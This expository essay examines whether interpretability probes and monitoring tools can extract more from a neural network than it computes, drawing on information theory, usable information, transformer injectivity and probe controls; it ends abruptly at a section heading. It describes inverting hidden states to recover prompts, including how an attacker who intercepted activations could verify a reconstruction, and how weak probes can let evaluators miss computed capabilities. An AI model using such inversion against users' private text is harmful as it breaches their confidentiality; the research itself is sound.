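# Can interpretability and monitoring tools extract more from a neural network than it computes?

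## What would it mean for a tool to see more than the system computes?

Interpretability researchers try to understand what artificial neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. They read the numbers inside a network with tools that range from small statistical classifiers to whole language models. In monitoring, a related practice, an operator watches a network while it runs in order to flag or stop it. People who rely on either practice assume that the tool's report describes the network. This assumption can fail because the tool is itself a program, and its report may include results that the tool computed and the network never did. How much a tool can extract, compared with what the network computes, is a question for information theory and the theory of computation as much as for experiment.

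Call the network under inspection the system, and any procedure that analyses it a tool.

### The system and its parts

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. The input is a list of numbers. A layer multiplies these numbers by stored constants called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that the layers produce for a particular input are called activations, and they change with every input.

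A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one new token, which joins the text before the next run. Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer's layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream, in which each token position has its own list of numbers. In every layer, an attention module brings in material from other positions, a second module transforms each position separately, and both add their results to the stream. The activations at a given depth are therefore the encoded input plus everything that earlier layers have written, and something written early can stay in the stream for many layers even if no later layer reads it.

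Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the input to every later forward pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, notes that the chain of thought can reveal capabilities and risks that do not show in the final output.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules while reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. It is the standard model of what any procedure can compute, however long it takes. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains that theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is bounded by some polynomial in the size *n* of the problem, such as *n*². Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes about *n*² steps by the schoolbook method. Splitting an *n*-digit number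 into its prime factors takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n* steps by the fastest method Aaronson cites. Nobody has proved that factoring has to be slow, but much of the encryption on the internet depends on its being slow.

Real networks lack the unlimited tape. They store each number in a fixed amount of bits, called the numerical precision. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in bfloat16, a format that gives each number sixteen bits and so at most 65,536 different values.

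### What a tool can reach

Tools differ in how much of the system they can access. Some can only send in text and examine the output, sometimes including token probabilities. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most current third-party evaluations work this way. Others also read activations, so they can follow what happens between input and output on the inputs they record. A tool with the weights can run the system on any input, recompute every activation, and alter some of them mid-run to see what changes downstream.

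The literature usually distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but papers define "grey-box" differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses it for limited access to internals, including activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of tool calls but no internals, typically a company that deploys somebody else's model. Only the first kind of access would let someone train a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from activations. Referring directly to outputs, activations and weights avoids the confusion.

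### A number and its factors

Suppose a network stores the number 3,233 in its activations while processing some text. A tool reads the activations, recovers the number, and reports its prime factors, 53 and 61. Did the tool find 53 and 61 in the network?

A single bfloat16 number cannot hold 3,233, because the format represents only multiples of 16 in that range. The nearest is 3,232, which has different prime factors (2 and 101). Suppose the network instead uses twelve activations, one for each binary digit of 110010100001. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of activations, can recover the number by multiplying the first activation by 2,048, the next by 1,024 and so on down to 1, then adding the results. But no weighted sum of the digits gives the smaller prime factor of every number that the twelve activations might hold. To find the factors, the tool needs a further procedure,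 such as trying the primes in order, which succeeds on the sixteenth attempt for 3,233.

Sixteen divisions take almost no time, but the small number stands in for one with, say, six hundred digits. Multiplying two primes to get a number that size is still quick, yet no publicly known method on a conventional computer can recover the primes from it in any practical time.

### Four readings of the question

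"More than the system computes" can mean more than it outputs, more than its activations contain, more than it has worked out, or more than it uses. The answer depends on which meaning is intended, and evidence that settles the question for one can leave it unresolved for another.

On one reading, a tool sees more than the system computes if it recovers something missing from the system's outputs. If the network never writes 3,233, or writes that it does not know the number, a tool that recovers 3,233 goes beyond the output, whether or not it also finds the factors. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures this kind of gap. It defines a model as knowing a fact to the extent that some scoring method ranks correct answers to a question above incorrect ones. The model has hidden knowledge when a score computed from its internals ranks answers better than any score computed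 from its output probabilities. On about 1,700 factual questions, a linear classifier reading the activations of three open-weight models outperformed the best output-based score by an average of 40% in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts, and the researchers had to add it to the candidates by hand. The definition requires a comparison with every possible output-based score, but the experiment could try only a few. The classifier was also trained on about 2,000 questions, while the output-based scores had no such training.

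What the activations carry is a matter of information in Claude Shannon's sense. The mutual information between two variables, as Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets it out, is the entropy of one (the average surprise at learning its value) minus the entropy that remains once the other is given: *I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*). Nothing here limits the effort of drawing the conclusion. A whole number has exactly one set of prime factors, so given 3,233 no uncertainty about them remains, and activations that hold the number carry 53 and 61 in full even if no layer ever divided anything. On this reading the tool has added nothing. The sense is a generous one, though. The same twelve activations also carry the remainder of 3,233 on division by seven, the number of letters in its English name, and so on without end. (Whether any tool could exceed what activations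 carry in this sense is the subject of a theorem, the data processing inequality.)

Few people would say that a network that stores 3,233 has worked out its factors. Yet standard formal accounts of knowledge assume that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* gives codebreaking as a case where this assumption is unacceptable, because an adversary who lacks the computing power to factor a large number is not omniscient. Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, in which most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but could not readily name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers have the same content.

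One way to make the distinction exact is to limit the functions a reader may use for prediction. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) call this class of functions 𝒱 and measure how much the signal *X* lowers the reader's best achievable average surprise about *Y*: *I*𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = *H*𝒱(*Y*|∅) − *H*𝒱(*Y*|*X*), where ∅ stands for having no signal. This quantity equals Shannon's mutual information when 𝒱 contains every function, but can differ greatly from it otherwise. Their example is text encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. Given the public key, the encrypted text has the same Shannon information about any label as the plain text, but a reader limited to ordinary language-processing functions can use almost none of it until the text is decrypted. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*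 (2021) applies the idea to training data, which encryption makes harder to learn from without changing their Shannon information.

Suppose the reader in the factoring example can only take weighted sums. It can recover 3,233 from the twelve digits but has no general way to find the factors. If a later layer wrote 53 and 61 into the activations, digit by digit, the same reader could recover them, which would be evidence that something in the network had produced them but would not show how. A language model may simply have memorised 53 × 61 = 3,233, since it is a common textbook illustration of RSA. Aaronson's remedy is to ask about infinite families of questions, so that knowing the factors of one number means having a fast method for numbers of that kind. He concedes that the result depends on which family is chosen. The question of whether 432,150 is composite belongs to a hard family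 if the family contains arbitrary large numbers, but to a trivial one if it contains only numbers ending in zero.

Finally, a system may compute something without using it. A network might factor 3,233 in an early layer and then never read the result. Yetman gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the street layout and the ink available at the printing works. A walker who steers by the map does nothing that depends on the ink, so for the walker it represents only the streets. Factors that are in the activations but don't influence any output are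 like the ink.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects and found mismatches in both directions between what probes can decode and what affects the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the tokens belonging to the objects with activations from another image changed the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but the same replacement no longer changed the prediction.

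Tiwari and colleagues looked for the same split inside a single probe that separates true from false statements. They broke the activations of one layer into 16,384 learned components and ranked these twice, by how closely each lines up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False choice is to it. Twelve components were in the top hundred of both rankings. Removing 16 shared components flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing components that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, though it shifted the probe's reading far more. When they chose components on half the data and tested on the other half, removing the shared ones still flipped more answers, but by a smaller margin, 12.2% against 8.5%. The study covers one model, one layer and one task.

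### Who gets the credit

The practical danger in the factoring example is that an evaluator may credit the model with factoring that the tool did. An evaluator testing whether a model can break encryption may see an analysis of its activations produce "53 and 61" and conclude that it can, even though the tool would have produced the same factors if given 3,233 directly.

Aaronson discusses an extreme version of this, an argument from the philosophy of mind that a waterfall can count as playing chess because, with suitable labels for its initial and final states, its motion matches any computation. To get chess moves out of a waterfall in practice, someone would have to encode each position as a state of the water and decode the resulting state as a move. Aaronson conjectures that any program able to do this would play equally well without the waterfall, using similar time and memory. Complexity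 theorists face the same difficulty when they translate one problem into another, and they avoid it by requiring that the translation use less computing power than the problems themselves do. By that standard, if a tool can factor numbers itself, its output is poor evidence of whether a network has factored them.

Weakening the tool brings the opposite risk, that it will miss information the network has computed. Barez and colleagues point out that when a probe does badly, the information may be absent or the probe may not be expressive enough to extract it. Suppose the network does factor 3,233, and stores each binary digit of 53 as a pair of activations that are equal for a 0 and different for a 1. No weighted sum of the two activations separates "equal" from "different", so a linear probe fails to recover the digits, and the evaluator passes a model that has computed the factors. A probe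 with one small nonlinear layer would recover them.

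## Can activations hold information that the input did not?

A trained network's weights are fixed, so its activations depend only on its input. In Shannon's sense, they therefore can't carry more information about anything than the input does. But this result assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. For a reader with limited computing power, the activations can hold more usable information than the input.

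### Why processing cannot add information

The entropy of a variable *Y*, in bits, is *H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*), summed over the possible values of *Y*. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. Mutual information, *I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*X*), is the same if *X* and *Y* are swapped. If *X* is a roll of the eight-sided die and *Y* is whether the roll is even, then *H*(*Y*) = 1 and *H*(*Y*|*X*) = 0, so the roll gives 1 bit of information about whether it is even.

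According to the data processing inequality, *I*(*f*(*X*), *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*, *Y*) for any function *f*. The proof compares how uncertain someone is about *Y* when they know *X* and when they know only *f*(*X*). Someone who knows *X* can calculate *f*(*X*), so being told its value doesn't change their uncertainty, and *H*(*Y*|*X*) = *H*(*Y*|*X*, *f*(*X*)). Knowing only *f*(*X*) can't make their average uncertainty lower than knowing both, so *H*(*Y*|*X*, *f*(*X*)) ≤ *H*(*Y*|*f*(*X*)). Therefore *H*(*Y*|*X*) ≤ *H*(*Y*|*f*(*X*)), and subtracting both sides from *H*(*Y*) gives the inequality. The proof still works if *f* involves random choices, as long as they have no connection with *Y* except through *X*.

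Let *X* be a network's input, *A* its activations at some layer, and *R* the report of a tool that reads only *A*. The activations are a function of the input and the report is a function of the activations, so the mutual information with any property *Y* satisfies *I*(*R*, *Y*) ≤ *I*(*A*, *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*, *Y*). The first inequality can fail if the tool has another source of information about *Y*, such as web search or the prompt.

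This result holds regardless of what the network learned in training. Suppose the input is "The capital of France is" and a probe finds "Paris" in the activations. The input already contained that information, even though the word does not appear in it. Mutual information measures what someone could infer from the input if they knew exactly how inputs and properties are related, and that person could infer the capital from the country's name.

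### Do different inputs always produce different states?

The inequality only sets an upper limit, so activations might carry less information than the input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argued that activations carry exactly as much. Researchers at the time were training probes on BERT, a language model that turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which depends on the whole sentence. If a probe could predict a word's part of speech from its embedding, many took this as evidence that BERT had learned some grammar.

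Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences, and no two positions within them, ever produce the same embedding, so some function BERT⁻¹ can turn embeddings back into sentences. For a sentence *S* and a grammatical property *T*, applying the inequality twice gives *I*(*S*, *T*) ≥ *I*(BERT(*S*), *T*) ≥ *I*(BERT⁻¹(BERT(*S*)), *T*) = *I*(*S*, *T*). The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal, and the embeddings carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The argument relies only on BERT's embeddings being distinct. As Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues observed in *Conditional probing* (2021), giving each sentence its own whole number would preserve just as much information.

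Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. They also argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size, although the common practice was to keep probes small. Their own measurements show that real probes fall short of perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed embedding regardless of context. They assumed that a BERT embedding determines the word, which means it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the fastText embedding. Yet their estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages. The largest shortfall was in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty about part of speech. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set.

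They supported the assumption by pointing out that a continuous space has far more points than there are sentences, so the probability of two sentences landing on the same point should be zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. "Injective" means that distinct inputs always give distinct results. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The theorem concerns the state at the last position in the final layer, from which the model predicts its next token.

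The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights. Every operation in the transformer is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a convergent power series, and so is any combination of such operations. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One choice of weights that gives the two prompts different final states rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. If the prompts end differently, the construction switches off everything except the token and position embeddings. If the prompts differ earlier, it sets an attention head so that the last position draws almost entirely on the first mismatch. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore give the two prompts different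 final states with probability one. A limited vocabulary and context length allow only finitely many prompts, so the same holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues show that after any finite number of gradient descent steps, the weights still avoid the exceptional set with probability one. Except on another set of weights with no volume, a step can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into something without volume. Someone could still force a collision by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

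They then looked for collisions in six models or model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-position states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs. No two states were closer than their threshold of one millionth. The closest pair for Llama was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and compared the results. They found no collisions in this test either, among what they count as more than 343 billion pairs per model.

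Distinct states make it possible in principle to recover the prompt, and Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm, SIPIT, that does this using the weights and the states at every position in one layer. Each state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SIPIT works from left to right. It runs the network on candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first observed state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. It uses gradients to choose promising candidates first, but in the worst case it tries the whole vocabulary at each position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with about 65 minutes for trying tokens in random order. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open the harder problem of recovering a prompt from the last state alone.

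Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 small. Their method adjusts a continuous stand-in for the unknown token until the network's output matches the observed state, then looks for the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidate tokens. SIPIT did better on the same task, recovering 100% of 100 prompts against 96%, and took 0.65 seconds per token instead of about 30. Most of the slower method's errors involved very common words and punctuation ("the", "and", "of", the comma), which have closely packed embeddings. It rarely missed names, technical terms and digits. By the end of the prompt, a reconstruction with a wrong token leaves a mismatch with the observed states about ten orders of magnitude larger than a correct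 one does, so an attacker who intercepted the states could check a reconstruction without seeing the original text.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. This is right where the theorem applies, but it doesn't help with the factoring example. SIPIT can recover a prompt containing 3,233 from the activations, but they hold the factors 53 and 61 only in the sense that the prompt does. Injectivity is also a premise in a theorem about causal abstraction, the practice of matching a network's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm.

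### When the states run out

The theorem treats weights and activations as real numbers, and its guarantee holds everywhere outside some set with no volume. A computer can store only finitely many values of the weights, and a finite set has no volume, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover any of them. Pimentel and colleagues also set numerical precision aside, in a footnote. A simple count shows that finite precision matters.

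If a transformer's last-position state consists of 768 numbers at 16 bits each, it occupies 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits and has at most 2^12,288 possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, choosing one token takes log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.617 bits. There are therefore about 2^12,275 prompts of 786 tokens, few enough for each to have its own state. There are about 2^12,290.6 prompts of 787 tokens, roughly six for every possible state, so some of them must share a last-position state whatever the weights are. The network will predict the same next token for prompts that share a state.

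At 32 bits per number, the state has 24,576 bits, so the count guarantees a coincidence only from 1,574 tokens. The argument therefore applies to a model limited to 1,024 tokens of context at 16 bits but not at 32. Coincidences may still exist at 32 bits, but the count doesn't prove that they do.

Sampling would almost certainly miss these collisions. If prompts were spread evenly over the 2^12,288 values, two random prompts would collide with probability 1 in 2^12,288. Five billion pairs is about 2^32, so the expected number of collisions in the test would be around 2^−12,256. A sample would need about 2^6,144 prompts before a collision became likely. Testing every possible last token doesn't help either, because it covers only prompts identical up to that token. The large tests do show that collisions are rare among ordinary prompts, roughly less than one pair in a billion.

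States are spread unevenly, and coarse rounding makes this visible. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after reducing the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits, but that doesn't show what happens when the activations have fewer bits. Von Strauss (2025) tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen models in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. He found no collisions among his sampled prompts at full precision or with 8-bit activations, and a modest number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Hundreds of 4-bit numbers still allow far more combinations than any sample could cover, so these collisions must come from states that were already close together. Von Strauss also extends the proof that training preserves injectivity, but notes that it doesn't cover low-precision training or gradient clipping, both common in practice.

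Some near-collisions are predictable. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a sequence with the same sequence after repeating its last token once more. They prove that, if the influence of position fades with distance, the two last-position states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. This is compatible with injectivity, since two real numbers can be arbitrarily close and still differ. But at some length the difference becomes too small for the number format to represent, and the states become identical. When they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, because the experiment examined only the model's answers. Adding a hint that the digit might not be a one improved performance considerably.

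The same counting argument doesn't apply to a tool that reads the states at every position, because each additional token adds about 15.6 bits of text but 12,288 bits of state. So the claim that a network's activations preserve the whole prompt is much safer for all positions together than for the last one alone.

### Information that a limited reader can use

If activations carry at most what the input carries, and usually just that, mutual information can't separate a network that has factored a number from one that merely stores it. Usable information, or 𝒱-information, which Xu and colleagues define for a reader limited to a class of functions 𝒱, sometimes can. Each function *f* in the class takes a signal *x* and assigns probabilities to the possible values of *Y*. The conditional entropy becomes the lowest average surprise that any function in the class can achieve:

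*H*𝒱(*Y*|*X*) = inf over *f* in 𝒱 of the average of −log *f*[*x*](*y*).

Xu and colleagues require that a reader may always ignore the signal, so receiving it never raises this figure and 𝒱-information is never negative.

The data processing inequality fails for usable information. In the network that stores each digit of a prime factor as a pair of activations, equal for 0 and different for 1, suppose the four patterns 00, 11, 01 and 10 are equally likely for one digit. The pair determines the digit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But suppose a reader can only form a weighted sum of the two activations and turn it into a probability. Whatever the weights, the scores for 01 and 10 add up to the same total as the scores for 00 and 11, so the reader can't favour unequal pairs over equal ones. The best it can do is answer 50% every time, which makes its usable information 0. If the next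 layer writes the digit out as a single activation, the same reader can predict it with confidence arbitrarily close to 100%, so the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

Now suppose a stronger reader can run any procedure that finishes in practical time on a conventional computer. The example then needs a harder problem, such as factoring. Let the input *N* be the product of two random 300-digit primes, and let *Y* be the smaller prime, which has an entropy of about 987 bits. *N* determines *Y*, so the mutual information between them is also about 987 bits. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, this reader learns little about *Y* from *N* beyond what the size of *N* reveals. If a layer of the network wrote both primes into the activations, the reader would only have to copy the smaller one, and all 987 bits would be usable. The activations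 would then be far more informative than the input to any reader of this kind, even though the network had added no Shannon information about *Y*.

Usable information can rise only if the reader cannot do the processing itself. Suppose that for every function *f* in 𝒱, the class also contains "first apply *t*, then apply *f*". Anything the reader could predict from *t*(*X*) it could then predict from *X* by applying *t* itself, so *I*𝒱(*t*(*X*) → *Y*) ≤ *I*𝒱(*X* → *Y*), and the data processing inequality holds again. A reader with a fast factoring algorithm, for example, would gain nothing from a layer that factors. When usable information increases between two layers, the network has done something that the chosen reader could not, although this may have been looking up the answer in memory.

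Unlike mutual information, the measure also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Xu and colleagues point out that cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, a reader limited to practical computation can multiply two large primes to get their product, but can learn very little about the primes from the product.

One can measure what a network adds to its input by asking how much information the activations add for a reader who already has the input. In Shannon's sense they always add none, because they are a function of the input *X*. Hewitt and colleagues define the corresponding quantity for limited readers, *I*𝒱(*A* → *Y*|*B*) = *H*𝒱(*Y*|*B*) − *H*𝒱(*Y*|*B*, *A*), where *B* is any baseline the reader already has. If *B* is the number *N* and a layer's activations contain its factors explicitly, this quantity can be as large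 as 987 bits. Pimentel and colleagues had concluded from the argument about BERT that probing might be pointless. Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics of that argument but conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure.

Their method, conditional probing, estimates this quantity with two probes. One receives the baseline and the activations, and the other receives the baseline and zeros. The difference in their performance is what the activations add. Earlier studies had usually trained one probe on the activations alone and one on the baseline alone. That comparison is misleading if the activations and the baseline contain different parts of the answer. A layer might encode the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as "love" (a noun or a verb). Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one that just looks up each word, and the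 layer would seem to add nothing.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to two older language models, using the embeddings of individual words as the baseline. In ELMo, the old method found 0.20 bits of usable information about part of speech in the first layer after the embeddings and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing found 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent decline. In RoBERTa, the old method showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information available from the words themselves declined, while the information that depends on context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditional probing did not change the trend for named entities or sentiment.

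𝒱-information still assumes that the reader has found the best function in its class, but a probe trained on a few hundred examples may not have. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) instead describes a reader who starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a data set **d**. Bayesian mutual information is this reader's average surprise at *Y* without the signal minus the average surprise with it. The reader's beliefs determine the surprise in each case, and the true distribution determines how often each case occurs.

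This quantity can be negative. In their example, *X* and *Y* are independent and equally likely to take any of several values, but the reader initially believes that they tend to match. With two values, that reader gives a match a probability of 2/3. Without seeing *X*, its average surprise at *Y* is 1 bit. With *X*, the average surprise is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3 ≈ 1.085 bits, so seeing the signal increases it by 0.085 bits. 𝒱-information can't be negative on average, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that a version for single cases can be, when the reader would have predicted that case better without the signal.

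Pimentel and Cotterell show that the data processing inequality also fails for their measure, Bayesian mutual information, so a function of the signal can be more informative to a particular reader than the signal itself. Under standard technical conditions, their measure approaches Shannon mutual information as the data grow if the reader's possible beliefs include the true distribution, and 𝒱-information if they don't. With little data, it can differ considerably from these limits. In their experiments on grammatical labels, a probe trained on only a few examples made worse predictions from BERT's activations than it would have made from the label frequencies alone.

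## When a probe succeeds, did the network or the probe do the work?

To build a probe, a researcher runs the network on a set of inputs, saves the activations at one layer, and pairs them with labels, such as the part of speech of each word. Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels more probable, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on inputs it was not trained on. In ten-fold cross-validation, a common version of this test, the researcher splits the data into ten parts and trains ten probes, testing each on a different part after training it on the other nine.

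A linear probe computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*) from activations *h*. Each row of *A* produces a weighted sum for one label, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe adds at least one hidden layer, as in softmax(*W*₂*g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero. The hidden layer lets the probe compute things that no weighted sum can, such as whether two activations are unequal.

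High accuracy on new inputs shows that the activations and the probe together can predict the label, but not how much each contributed. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brain recordings, and *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes their warning about "decoding from the retina". Visual information reaches the brain through the retina, so by the data processing inequality a sufficiently complex decoder could identify objects from retinal activity alone, even though the retina does not recognise objects. Similarly, if each layer of a network depends only on the layer before, an unlimited probe can decode from the first layer anything that it can decode from the last. Its success therefore can't show where, or whether, the network computed the label.

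### Testing the probe on random labels

One way to measure a probe's own contribution is to give it a task that the network can't have learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with the language model ELMo and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

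They also tried a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. For this they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores pairs of words.

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
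| Grammatical dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical dependency | MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large MLP was almost as good at random tags as at real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence of what ELMo had learned. Even the linear probe memorised enough random tags to score 71.2% on them. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely affected accuracy on the real task but made memorisation much harder. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably improve selectivity, although it was then the most popular way to limit probes.

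In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually gave the correct singular tag. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the MLP had picked up separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them itself. If so, the combined label came from the probe, not ELMo.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) exposed a weakness in control tasks. Its method trains a prompt that gets the language model to produce the labels, without a separate classifier. This should leave little for a probe to learn on its own, yet the method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective method in the comparison, which would suggest that the probe was learning the task itself, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the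 assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Random tags depend on word identity, which the activations carry, so a network that makes words easy to identify also makes random tags easy to learn.

Control tasks detect memorisation, but they don't detect a tool that computes the answer by a general rule. Suppose a tool reads 3,233 from the activations and factors it with its own algorithm. It will do very well on real factors and badly on random labels, because no algorithm predicts those. Its selectivity will be high even though the network factored nothing.

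Researchers still use such controls and now tailor them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought would lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the true labels among activations at the same position. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position can't explain the whole result.

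*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences. On a task that involves tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. This rules out lucky fits to noise, but not the possibility that the probe did the counting itself.

### Testing the probe on a random network

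Another check is to run the same probe on a network that has learned nothing. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional content, because it tested many places without correcting for chance hits. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT. They gave all its weights random values, so it had learned nothing from text, then ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance in cross-validation.

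A random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern of activations, so the average of these patterns probably retains some trace of which words occurred. A probe can then learn from its training labels that the pattern for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Its success may therefore rest on real information about sentiment, unlike the salmon result, which was a statistical accident, but only the probe has learned to recognise that information.

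Méloux and colleagues test this by training the same kind of probe on the real network and on *B* copies with fresh random weights. They then calculate *p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1), where *k* is the number of copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the real network. With their 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the probe does at least as well on even one copy, *p* is at least 0.095, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

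They applied the test to sentiment in trained BERT, using 1,000 review sentences. Probes at every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, tested on 500 sentences, the middle layers passed. The sentiment result shows that a comparison with guessing, which many probing studies rely on, can make an untrained network appear to have learned something. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers and a test with 20 copies has little power to detect a small difference.

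The random baseline also applies to the factoring tool. If a random network's activations preserve the number 3,233, the tool will find 53 and 61 there too, so finding them in a trained network doesn't show that the network factored the number.

A trained network and a random one can give a probe similar accuracy for different reasons, as Hewitt and Liang found when they compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers were untrained. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on the untrained version and 96.6% on the trained second layer. Accuracy alone suggests that training added almost nothing, but selectivity was 20.6 in the untrained version and 31.4 in the trained one. Word identity was harder to recover from the trained layer, so a probe there had to rely more on something other than memorised words. A random network may keep its input in a more convenient form than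 a trained network does, so it is a demanding baseline but sometimes a misleading one.

### Random networks and sparse autoencoders

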